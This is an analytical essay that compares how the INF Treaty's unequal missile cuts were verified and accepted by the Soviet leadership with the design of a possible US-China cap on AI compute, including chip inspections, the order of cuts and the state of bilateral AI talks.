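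Starting from the forces deployed in 1987, the Soviet Union had to remove 1,100 warheads to get down to 180, and the United States had to remove 249. The Soviet Union therefore gave up its entire surplus of 851 warheads in the first phase, and each side removed its remaining 180 in the last seven months. If the treaty had collapsed at month 29, the Soviet Union would have lost its three-to-one lead and the two sides would have had equal forces.

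Richter's yearly totals show how the forces shrank in practice. The table includes stored missiles and counts each missile as carrying the maximum number of warheads for its type.

| Start of June | Soviet intermediate-range missiles | Warheads they could carry | US missiles, one warhead each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 889 | 2,197 | 677 |
| 1989 | 467 | 1,391 | 513 |
| 1990 | 200 | 600 | 351 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

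On each anniversary before the last, the Soviet Union still had the larger force, measured in warheads, although by June 1990 it had fewer missiles than the United States. The United States left more of its work to the end, destroying 52 percent of its missiles in the final year, compared with 22 percent for the Soviet Union. It closed no sites in the second year.

A different schedule for the shorter-range missiles put them out of use before they were destroyed. Both countries had 90 days to move deployed missiles and all launchers to elimination sites, and had to keep missiles and launchers at least 1,000 kilometers apart. The Soviet Union sent the missiles to Saryozek, in Kazakhstan, and the launchers to Stan'kovo, in the western Soviet Union. It could not have reassembled the force quickly, even while hundreds of the missiles were intact.

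### From declaration to inspection

Each government began by declaring what it had and where. Both updated this 1987 data when the treaty entered into force and every six months after that. They also gave 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and reported each destruction or completed move within 48 hours.

Baseline inspections started on 1 July 1988 and lasted 60 days. Teams of ten visited the declared sites, apart from missile factories, to compare the declarations with what was there. Special teams also measured each type of missile to give later inspectors a standard to check against. *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*, part of the official history of the U.S. On-Site Inspection Agency, describes the general approach as "low" technology. The inspectors looked around a defined area and took a few measurements of length, diameter and weight.

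Other inspectors then watched the destruction. Crews removed the nuclear warheads and guidance parts, then exploded, burned, crushed or cut up the missiles. The Soviet Union also destroyed 72 SS-20s by launching them unarmed, which the treaty allowed for the first six months. When a base had no missiles or equipment left, inspectors confirmed this in a close-out inspection.

Before a short-notice visit, a team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and equipment from leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

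Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Americans were at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, that had assembled SS-20s, and the Soviets were at one in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II motors.

### Equal rights and unequal exposure

Richter's count of 133 Soviet and 34 American sites comes from the 1987 data. After the governments had corrected for facilities at the same place, the numbers were 130 and 31. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists the inspections each side had made by June 1994:

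| Type | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Destruction | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Continuous monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

The Soviet Union had to admit three or four times as many teams as the United States when the right to inspect depended on the number of sites. When the treaty set a quota, both sides had the same number of visits and used them all. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives final totals of 851 and 540. The second figure is lower than the agency's total seven years earlier, so the two sources must have counted inspections differently.

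Equal quotas gave unequal coverage because the side with fewer sites was easier to check with the same number of visits. Suppose one side hid a violation at a declared site for a year, and inspectors visited 20 different sites chosen at random. They would have a 65 percent chance of visiting that site if there were 31 in total, but only a 15 percent chance if there were 130. The treaty softened this a little by barring either side from using more than half its yearly visits in any one country that hosted the other's missiles.

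The right to watch one factory was also worth more to the United States. Votkinsk was still building a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, so American inspectors had something to check, whereas production of Pershing II motors at Magna had ended in 1987.

Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* reports initial American estimates that the work would require up to 400 staff and cost more than $120 million a year.

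### Why zero was easier to check

After May 1991, any working SS-20 that an inspector found was a violation. Under the Reykjavik limit of 100 warheads, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s, so finding one would not have proved a violation. Inspectors would have had to find 34 and show that they had not counted the same missile twice. That is hard when only one short-notice inspection can take place at a time, as under the INF Treaty, because missiles can move between other sites while a team is traveling.

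A missile force permitted under a cap needs spare parts, trained crews, repair shops and test flights, any of which could support a larger, illegal force. The INF Treaty's ban required all of these to stop, so a single test flight would have been evidence of cheating, even if nobody had counted the missiles.

Verification becomes much harder when something permitted looks like something banned, as the SS-25 did. One of its stages differed from the banned SS-20's by only a few centimeters, and it traveled in a sealed canister that could have hidden an SS-20. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray machine large enough to scan rail cars. The two governments did not agree on standard equipment until December 1989, by which time the Soviet Union had destroyed all its shorter-range missiles. In March 1990, Soviet officials let three cars leave without a scan because the two sides had not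 yet agreed that the machine was ready. A formal complaint from the American secretary of state and a meeting of experts settled the dispute.

At the bases, inspectors measured radiation to tell the missiles apart, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, another part of the agency's history, explains that they compared the neutron readings from each canister with benchmarks taken in 1989. If the readings differed by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. Whatever the readings showed, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and look inside.

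A limit of zero did not help either government find missiles at undeclared sites. The treaty allowed short-notice inspections only at declared sites, although Richter describes them as "anytime, anywhere". Each government had to search for hidden missiles with satellites and its own intelligence. The inspections ended in May 2001, so these were the only tools left when the dispute over Russia's cruise missile began.

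### The same steps for chips

A cap on compute stocks would still allow each side some compute, so inspectors would have to keep counting it for as long as the cap lasted. Drafters could still use the INF sequence as a starting point.

| INF step | Counterpart for chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | A list of chips by type, serial number, owner, main user and location | Smuggled and rented chips |
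| Baseline inspection | A count at every registered data center, checked against sales records and electricity use | Unregistered data centers |
| Observed destruction | Inspectors watch operators seal or scrap chips | Sealed chips can be restarted |
| Close-out | A check that a former data center has no AI chips | The owner can refit the building |
| Short-notice visits | Visits to registered and suspected sites | Commercial and military secrets |
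| Factory monitoring | Tracking each new chip from the factory to its data center | Nvidia's main supplier is in Taiwan |

Scher and colleagues propose to find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity monitoring, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers. They expect new chips to be easier to track because so few companies make them. Once the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors would first have to establish whether the chips are being used to train new models or run existing ones. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access, but hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually allow this check with fewer visits.

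That is much more intrusive than anything in the INF Treaty. At Votkinsk, the American inspectors never had the right to enter the plant, and on other inspections only the host could operate the cameras. A data center contains trade secrets and customers' data as well as chips. China might not admit inspectors on such terms, and American companies might not like them either. The technical checks are also unfinished, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes.

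Inspections in Taiwan would raise a harder version of a problem that the INF parties had in Western Europe. Many American missiles were based there, so the United States signed an agreement with five host countries that let Soviet inspectors in and gave the hosts a role in escorting them. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a host country. The parties could instead count chips when they arrive at a registered data center, but would miss any that disappeared on the way.

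### If one side stops halfway

The order of cuts matters more for compute than it did for missiles, because the starting ratio is larger. Suppose both countries agree to cut to 500,000 H100-equivalents each, from about 14 million in the United States and 1 million in China.

| Order of cuts | Point at which the deal breaks | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal interim limit of 1 million, as in the INF Treaty | At the interim date | 1 million | 1 million | 1 to 1 |
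| Each side completes the same share of its own cut | After half of each cut | 7.25 million | 750,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Chip for chip | When China reaches 500,000 | 13.5 million | 500,000 | 27 to 1 |

The INF order would be the riskiest of the three for Washington, which would give up its whole lead before China had switched off any chips. Chip-for-chip cuts would put the risk on Beijing, since China would finish while the United States still had 96 percent of its chips. If both sides completed the same share of their cuts at each step, a collapse of the agreement halfway through would leave the American lead smaller but still large. This proportional order is probably the easiest to defend in both capitals, although each would prefer another one.

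Idling chips before scrapping them would reduce the risk for the side that cuts more, because its operators could restart them, unlike an SS-20 that has been blown up. The ability to restart also makes idling less reassuring to the other side. Drafters could copy the treatment of shorter-range missiles by having operators remove the equipment that links chips into a cluster and store it far away under seal. A restart would then take longer and be easier to see. Idle chips would also lose value in storage as newer ones overtake them.

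Interim dates would have to be much closer together than in 1988. If a country's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows about tenfold in 29 months, so a party that ignored the agreement could change the balance completely before the first deadline. Quarterly limits would be safer and would also give each government regular evidence of the other's intentions. *Routine Closeout Inspections*, also from the agency's history, says that steady destruction and site closures signaled adherence to the treaty.

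Washington might offer to relax export controls in return for Chinese limits or inspections, which would raise a separate timing problem. If Washington relaxed the controls first and Beijing then expelled the inspectors, China would keep the chips Nvidia had already delivered. If Beijing first declared all its chips and data centers, it would reveal which ones it had obtained through smuggling or shell companies, and it could not take that information back. The United States could then use it to tighten enforcement.

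With small installments, either government could stop after any round and lose at most one installment. China could open one group of data centers to inspectors, the United States could then license perhaps 100,000 H100-equivalents for delivery to registered sites, and inspectors could confirm their arrival before the next round. Beijing might also want a promise that Washington would not punish past smuggling that the declarations revealed.

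### Whether AI can be counted at all

Some critics think this approach is mistaken because AI has no unit that inspectors can count. *AI Dialogue with China*, written by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, before a meeting between Trump and Xi, argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage" for AI. The comparison is with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of battleships. The paper says that nobody can count a model's parameters (the numbers a developer adjusts in training) in a way that tracks what the model can do, and that a research program that obeys an AI treaty looks just like one that violates it.

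Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, they call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in inventory. They name the real units of competition as hours of chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and say none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings. (A note at the end says that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of the paper from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors.)

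The critics are right about capability. A chip count does not show how good a country's models are, what the country uses them for, or whether its researchers have found a better training method. Copying a model's weights to another country also leaves the count unchanged.

Their argument is weaker for the chips themselves. R Street's example is parameters, which a compute cap would not count. Chips are physical objects, and an inspector can work out the most computation they could perform from their number and type. Even at full speed, 500,000 H100s cannot perform more than about 3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at 8-bit precision, or about half that at 16-bit precision. The INF Treaty used the same kind of upper bound when it counted every missile as carrying the maximum number of warheads for its type, without checking each one.

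The naval example also fits the argument poorly. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, so the other parties needed a plan for a party's withdrawal, not a better way to count ships. R Street's other example, the secret Soviet biological weapons program that followed the 1972 ban, is a better warning for AI research, which a few people can do in secret. It applies less well to large stocks of chips, which need buildings and a lot of electricity.

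Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on hardware, including chips that buyers already have, and enforcing those controls also requires knowing where the chips are. They could reply that export controls do some good even when they leak, and need no Chinese cooperation, whereas an equal limit requires confidence in the other side's total. The leaks they describe are real. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case about servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

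Such leaks matter more under a lower cap. Epoch AI puts the number of smuggled chips at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If none of them were counted, they would amount to between 1 and 6 percent of a cap of 28 million, which the United States could probably tolerate. Under a cap of 500,000, China's uncounted chips alone could come to more than three times its legal allowance.

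## Why the Soviet leadership accepted larger cuts

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to admit more inspectors. Earlier Soviet governments would probably have refused, since their negotiators insisted on equal numbers in any reduction. Western governments called the 1973 Vienna talks on NATO and Warsaw Pact troops in Central Europe "mutual and balanced force reductions", but the Soviet Union would not accept the word "balanced" in the official title. The Warsaw Pact had more troops in the region, so the word implied that it would have to cut more.

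The Vienna talks had still produced no agreement when the Politburo, the committee of senior Communist Party leaders that ran the country, discussed them in May 1987. In *Anatoly Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 8 May 1987*, Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev (1987) recorded one speaker asking whether to admit that the Soviet side had more troops than NATO in the area under negotiation. "We were cunning for 13 years," the speaker said. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, agreed that they should state the imbalance openly.

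By then Gorbachev had already accepted most of the unequal missile cuts. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* calls the treaty "hugely unequal" but says that Soviet leaders thought it served their country's interests.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that the United States now had missiles of its own to trade. Moscow refused a limit of zero in 1981, when there were no American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and accepted it for Europe at Reykjavik in October 1986, almost three years after the first ones arrived. As Savranskaya and Blanton describe it, Soviet leaders saw the Pershing II as a weapon for killing them before they could respond. At a meeting to prepare for a summit, Gorbachev called the missiles "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought the Pershing II lacked the range and accuracy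 for such a strike, but Gorbachev did not believe them.

Gorbachev's circle may also have stopped measuring security by counting weapons. Part of this change began in the General Staff, which studied the official plan to advance through Europe at 150 kilometers a day. Its studies, from 1968 and 1972, found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not manage even 50, and that most would die of radiation. If a nuclear war would ruin the Soviet Union's own offensive, a large stock of missiles for such a war was worth less than it appeared. *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), an assessment by the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, describes the new doctrine as "reasonable sufficiency", under which the Soviet Union needed enough weapons to deter an attack but did not need strict parity in every category.

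The slowing economy gave Gorbachev another reason. The Directorate of Intelligence estimated that Soviet growth had fallen from 4 percent a year in 1966–75 to 2.2 percent in the early 1980s. If military spending had kept growing at its earlier pace, it would have taken nearly 20 percent of national output by the mid-1980s. Gorbachev wanted to invest in civilian industry, and arms control could give him time to do it. He also suspected that Western governments wanted the Soviet Union to exhaust itself matching every NATO build-up, according to the commentary on Chernyaev's *Notes from the Politburo Meeting, 8 May 1987*.

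The treaty promised political gains too. Gorbachev mainly wanted to halve both sides' long-range arsenals while Reagan was still president. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in a memorandum of 25 February 1987 that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that the Republican right was running the administration. He thought only a major Soviet initiative, such as a separate INF deal, would get serious talks going. Such a deal would also be popular in Western Europe. In April, Time's *Now Super Zero* called Gorbachev "the man who keeps saying yes". By November, according to an American memo that the National Security Archive published, US polling found that Europeans viewed him more favorably than Reagan, with figures of 83 percent for Britain and 80 percent for Germany.

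Gorbachev had good reasons to sign, but he could still have failed if his generals had a veto. The Directorate of Intelligence reports that, to prevent this, he kept senior officers away from his predecessor's funeral, denied the defense minister full membership of the Politburo, and gave civilian advisers a larger role in arms control. In July 1985 he reportedly told the high command that the party ran the military.

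Gorbachev could also use the generals' own proposal against them. In January 1986 he called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons in stages, with intermediate-range missiles in Europe among those to be eliminated in the first stage. Akhromeyev had written the plan with a few military experts and Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister. According to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, whom Savranskaya and Blanton cite, they thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. When Gorbachev pursued the plan in earnest, the generals could hardly object to removing missiles they had offered to remove.

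### Four decisions, October 1986 to July 1987

The Soviet leadership reached the treaty in four steps, and its reasons were not the same each time.

| Decision | What the Soviet Union gave up | Main reasons in the record of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik, October 1986 | SS-20s in Europe, and the demand to count British and French weapons | The economy, and the need for a breakthrough |
| Politburo, 26 February 1987 | The link between these missiles and American missile defense | Public opinion, and strategic cuts under Reagan |
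| Shultz's visit, April 1987 | Shorter-range missiles, including the SS-23 | The threat of a matching American deployment |
| Announcement of July 1987 | The last 100 warheads, in Asia | The concerns of Asian governments |

Gorbachev went to Reykjavik ready to make concessions on intermediate-range missiles. On 8 October 1986 he told the Politburo that these were necessary because the arms race was overloading the economy, according to a *Der Spiegel* account that National Review reposted. He added that the leadership could no longer treat security "from a purely arithmetical standpoint". Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, objected to such an abrupt turn but called deploying the SS-20 a major error.

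At the summit, the Soviet side offered to cut its European missiles only if both countries also cut their strategic weapons and the United States accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile defense partly based in space. Akhromeyev accepted the larger missile cuts on those terms. Reagan would not limit SDI, so there was no deal.

In February 1987 the Politburo dropped those terms. The notes of its meeting, in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), are the most direct evidence of its members' thinking. The members talked a lot about public opinion. The Soviet Union was ending its moratorium on nuclear tests that day, and Shevardnadze wanted to "compensate with something". Yegor Ligachev, the second-ranking party leader, said that agreeing to cut the missiles would win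 over public opinion and leave Soviet defense no weaker. The defense minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, reminded the others of the British and French missiles. Gorbachev answered that there would be no war with Britain or France. In the notes, the Pershings come up once, and the cost of the arms race to the Soviet economy never does.

Gorbachev hesitated. He said the Soviet Union needed the SS-20s to delay SDI, although a year earlier he had told the Politburo to stop being afraid of it, and Soviet scientists doubted it would work. He also asked whether Moscow could "sell" the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were fighting. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, told him the Americans wanted neither. By the end of the meeting, Gorbachev had agreed to separate the missiles from the package. He suggested announcing the decision in mid-March, but announced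 it two days after the meeting.

These notes may leave out some of the leaders' reasons. The National Security Archive thinks the leaders had probably made a preliminary decision in private before the session began. It also says that every Politburo member present, including Sokolov, spoke for the change, but the notes include only one remark by Sokolov, the reminder about British and French missiles.

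On shorter-range missiles, Shultz could only threaten a future deployment, so the Pershing II does not explain the next concession. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev complained to Shultz on 14 April 1987 that the Americans kept demanding concessions and did not treat the Soviet Union as a great power. Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you." Gorbachev still agreed to include the SS-23. Two days later he told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and, according to the National Security Archive's summary, did not mention what he had conceded.

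Gorbachev told them formally on 9 July, after NATO had accepted the double zero. According to the same summary, he raised the unequal numbers himself and said that even disproportionate cuts were justified because they would "clear Europe from nuclear weapons". He added that including the SS-23 would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing IBs in West Germany. West Germany had no Pershing IBs, so he may have meant its Pershing IAs or the American idea of converting Pershing IIs. Savranskaya and Blanton place this session after Kohl's decision to scrap the German missiles, but Kohl announced that decision seven weeks later, so Gorbachev could only hope for it on 9 July.

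Two weeks later, Gorbachev gave up the last 100 warheads in Asia. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* reports that he presented this in written answers to an Indonesian newspaper as a concession to Asian countries. He did not ask the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea or the Philippines, although Soviet military leaders had worried about American bombers in the region.

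Rowny, Reagan's adviser, said in his recollections for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Japan and China had pressed Moscow by stressing Reagan's political difficulties rather than their own safety. They argued that Reagan would have trouble getting the treaty ratified if any missiles remained, because zero was easier to verify than a small number. That argument would have appealed to a Soviet leader who wanted a treaty quickly.

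### What the participants said later

The memoirs need more care than the notes because the men who wrote them were arguing about who had given up the SS-23. Shevardnadze wrote in 1991 that Akhromeyev had sat next to Gorbachev during the negotiations on this class of missile. A year later, Akhromeyev and Kornienko wrote in their joint memoir that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had deliberately not invited Akhromeyev. Savranskaya and Blanton checked both accounts against the transcripts of 13 and 14 April 1987 and found that Akhromeyev arrived only when the discussion moved from shorter-range missiles to strategic weapons. Press reports the next day gave the impression that he had been present throughout.

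The transcripts support Akhromeyev on that point, which makes the rest of his account easier to believe, though he was on the losing side and had reason to complain. He wrote that officers who criticized the concession at party meetings were threatened with discipline, and that the military gave in only a week before the December summit. According to Grachev, Sokolov had called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced Sokolov with a more loyal general, Dmitry Yazov, at the end of May 1987, after a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed in central Moscow.

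Gorbachev recalled more agreement in an interview with Lifflander (2012) in *Q&A*, 25 years after the signing, saying that senior officials from the Defense Ministry and the defense industry had reached a consensus in favor of the treaty. That consensus may have been a formal one, reached after months of pressure. He also gave the Pershing II a larger role than it has in the February notes, and put its flight time to Moscow at five minutes, whereas Yazov had said ten in 1988. Gorbachev's other regret was that the Soviet Union had ever deployed the SS-20. Gromyko had said much the same in 1986, so this was not just hindsight.

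Historians also know about the General Staff's change of mind largely from later interviews and a 2006 conference, because the General Staff's archives remain closed. Those sources are good evidence that some planners had doubts, but they do not show that the doubts influenced the Politburo in 1987.

On the economy, Gorbachev said different things in private and in public. In October 1986 he warned the Politburo that another arms race would finish the country. Later that month, after Reykjavik, he told television viewers that Washington wanted to "bleed the Soviet Union white economically", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Speech Blames U.S. for Cost of Arms Race*. *Arms Control or Bust for Soviets?* (Conine, 1986) adds that Gorbachev warned the Americans this would not work. He had a motive for each version, since sounding alarmed might win over his colleagues and sounding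 confident might impress Washington.

The bigger problem with the economic explanation is that the treaty itself could save little money. The Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles, and the SS-23s were expensive to destroy. The Directorate of Intelligence believed that earlier investment let the defense industry build most of what the military expected to buy through 1989. Gorbachev could therefore argue for moving new investment to civilian industry with or without a treaty. Economic strain is a good explanation for why he wanted to end the arms race, but a weaker one for why he accepted these terms.

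### What the equal terms contributed

The Americans had been offering equal terms since 1981, so those terms cannot explain why the Soviet leadership changed its mind. It accepted the larger cut only after other things had changed.

The American principle of equality affected what the Soviet Union could gain by keeping some of its missiles, because Washington claimed the right to match them. If Moscow kept 100 warheads in Asia, for example, the United States said it could station 100 of its own in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory. Only a limit of zero ruled out such deployments. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev's willingness to accept that principle was one of three Soviet moves that made the April meeting a breakthrough.

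Reciprocity also mattered to Gorbachev as a matter of status. After the Washington summit he told the Politburo that he and Reagan had spoken "as equals". He told Lifflander that Moscow would accept any inspection the Americans wanted, but "strictly on the basis of reciprocity", which was why it had insisted on monitoring the factory in Utah. Moscow wanted this right even though there was little left to inspect at the factory.

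Nobody offered the Politburo the same cuts in openly unequal language, so there is no direct evidence of how it would have reacted. The quarrel over the word "balanced" suggests that the Politburo would have found such an offer much harder to accept.

### Defending the treaty in Moscow

The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, opened televised hearings on the treaty in February 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Scarce as Soviets Open INF ‘Hearings’*, several speakers said many citizens thought Moscow had given away too much. Shevardnadze responded to the complaint that the Soviet Union would destroy 1,750 missiles and the United States 859, figures that match the first exchange of data. "The final result is what counts," he said, and that result was zero on both sides. He also called the treaty a "balanced compromise", although Soviet diplomats had refused the word "balanced"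 in 1973.

Yazov, the new defense minister, argued that the treaty would remove a real military threat, the American Pershing missiles that could reach Soviet targets within ten minutes. He added that the Soviet Union had gained in "political and moral standing". Shevardnadze had addressed the objection that the cuts were unequal by saying that both sides would end at zero, while Yazov explained what the country got in return.

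The hearings are weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. No one dissented in the first two hours. An American reporter asked a Soviet official where their Jesse Helms was, referring to the North Carolina senator leading the opposition to the treaty in Washington. "We have to create our own Jesse Helms," the official replied. When Ligachev called for votes against setting up a committee, he immediately answered "Nyet" himself.

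The real objections came from inside the military and were mostly about the SS-23. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the missile was new and technically advanced, the army was proud of it, diplomats could have traded it for something valuable, and it had stayed below the treaty's range limit in tests. On 29 December 1987, three weeks after the signing, party members in the General Staff's legal and treaty department met to air their grievances. A report on the meeting, sent to Gorbachev in February, was positive overall but mentioned significant Soviet concessions and poor communication between ministries.

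Gorbachev also recalled the episode later, reminding a foreign visitor that Shultz had demanded the SS-23 "at this very table", according to a record of their conversation in the University of Maryland Digital Archive.

### The American critics and the Senate

Some prominent American critics, including former President Richard Nixon, his secretary of state Henry Kissinger, and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, thought the West had conceded more. According to the National Security Archive, they objected that the treaty would remove nuclear weapons from Europe and leave the Soviet Union with a large advantage in conventional forces. Soviet critics looked at what each side destroyed, while these Americans looked at what each side would have left. By that measure, NATO could lose more than the Warsaw Pact while giving up fewer missiles, because it relied on nuclear weapons to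 make up for its smaller armies.

A 1987 article in the files of the Reagan Library (2023), apparently by Kissinger, warned of a "grave crisis of confidence" in the alliance. The writer said the doubts now came from America's oldest friends, not its usual critics.

Kissinger had played a small part in bringing about the treaty. In early February 1987 he visited Moscow with a group from the Council on Foreign Relations. The group told Akhromeyev that the talks would make no progress while the Soviet side insisted on its package. Yakovlev analyzed the visit in the memorandum that helped persuade Gorbachev to drop the package. Kissinger had also cited the Soviet advantage in conventional forces to Akhromeyev as an argument against abolishing all nuclear weapons. Akhromeyev replied that Moscow had offered in June 1986 to reduce conventional forces in Europe by 25 percent and had received no answer.

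The critics understood the Soviet General Staff well. General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert, later wrote that Akhromeyev had expected to make full use of the conventional advantage if the Americans ever agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. The critics were less accurate about Gorbachev, who wanted to cut conventional forces too. He raised the subject at the Washington summit, where Reagan was not prepared to discuss it, and announced large cuts at the United Nations a year later. The CIA made a similar mistake. Two weeks before the signing, its deputy director, Robert Gates, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that "protect existing Soviet advantages".

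The treaty was popular with American voters. A *Washington Post* poll a week after the signing put Reagan's approval rating at 58 percent, up from 50. In the same poll, 65 percent of respondents had a favorable impression of Gorbachev, compared with 61 percent for Reagan. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988. Both leaders had to answer critics, but only Reagan could point out that the other side was destroying more missiles.

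### What the larger cut depended on

A single case cannot prove that any condition was strictly necessary. For four of them, though, the evidence is good enough to doubt that the Soviet Union would have signed without them:

- **Something to remove or prevent.** Moscow refused zero when there were no American missiles in Europe, and it gave up the SS-23 only after Shultz threatened to match it. The deployment did not work by itself, however. The Soviet delegation walked out when the missiles arrived, and Dobrynin wrote later that Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of what Washington intended.
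- **Enough left over.** Ligachev said that Soviet defense would be no weaker, and Gorbachev said that removing the missiles would change nothing in relation to Britain and France. Both were relying on the large arsenal that the treaty did not touch.
- **A further gain in view.** The Politburo separated the missiles from SDI because it hoped for better public opinion and quick progress on strategic arms. It had no strategic treaty by the time Reagan left office, so what mattered in 1987 was the expectation.
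- **Control over the people who would lose.** This applies mainly to the SS-23. The military accepted the loss of the SS-20s more readily, but Gorbachev had to keep Akhromeyev out of the room to give up the newer missile.

The evidence that economic strain and equal terms influenced the decision is only suggestive. Gorbachev clearly worried about the economy, but his colleagues did not discuss it when they made the decisive concession in February. Equal terms helped him defend the result and gave him a reason to go all the way to zero, but they had not persuaded his predecessors.

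Trust may also have helped. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that two summits with Reagan had made the United States seem less threatening by early 1987. But in the February meeting Gorbachev told the Politburo that America's "sole interest" was power and that the competition would continue in any case. He evidently did not need much trust in the United States to accept the larger cut.

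## Whether Washington or Beijing would accept the larger share

The Soviet Union cut more in 1987 because the deal removed a threat and left it with enough other weapons, and because Gorbachev could overrule those who objected. A compute cap could put the larger burden on either country, since an equal ceiling would fall mostly on the United States, while a freeze would hold China in second place. Neither government has proposed a cap, so the best evidence of whether either would accept the larger burden is what they have agreed to and refused so far, and what each could offer the other.

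### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. According to Chinese state radio, as cited by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, China called the exchange professional and constructive but also objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

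Trump and Xi restarted the talks in Beijing in May 2026. In September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China's foreign ministry listed both in an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country could count. He adds that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents.

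Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Bessent also said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

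None of these agreements requires either country to give up any compute. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want to keep it that way for now. They argue that the dialogue should not be a negotiation, and that neither side should adopt a safety measure only because the other does. Each would describe how it tests models and limits risks, and the other could copy whatever it found useful. This would follow the example of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each government announced a policy it already wanted for its own reasons. They reject trading better chips for Chinese limits. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favored discussing chip exports in separate meetings, which he said might improve the atmosphere.

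This approach works for steps that each country would take alone, but a compute cap is not one of them. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Washington would therefore cut only if Beijing accepted a limit too, so a cap would have to be a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that "red lines" might come later, once the two sides trust each other a little more.

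The R Street Institute accepts talks but doesn't want Washington to sign anything. It worries that finance ministry officials will want something to show for a summit and agree to binding commitments with measurable targets. In its view, any limit would hold back the country that obeys it and help the one that does not. McGuire, in the same VOA article, is less worried about an ambitious deal because he thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear.

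### A cap that mainly cuts American compute

If an equal ceiling were set above China's compute holdings but below America's, only the United States would have to cut, and it would not remove any threat to itself by doing so. The Soviet Union made the larger cut in 1987, but in return the United States eliminated the Pershing II missiles that threatened it. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, the ceiling would weaken that defense while leaving the attackers' models in use.

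Washington would get a limit on the future growth of China's compute, much as Moscow prevented further American deployments in 1987. The value of that limit depends on how fast China's compute is likely to grow without it. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and a government that believes this has little reason to make concessions to limit them.

A better reason would be fear of AI itself. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could cause human extinction, that even a 10 percent chance is unacceptable, and that both countries would therefore gain from a halt. They add that a halt would reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse, so a government could support it without believing in the worst case. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

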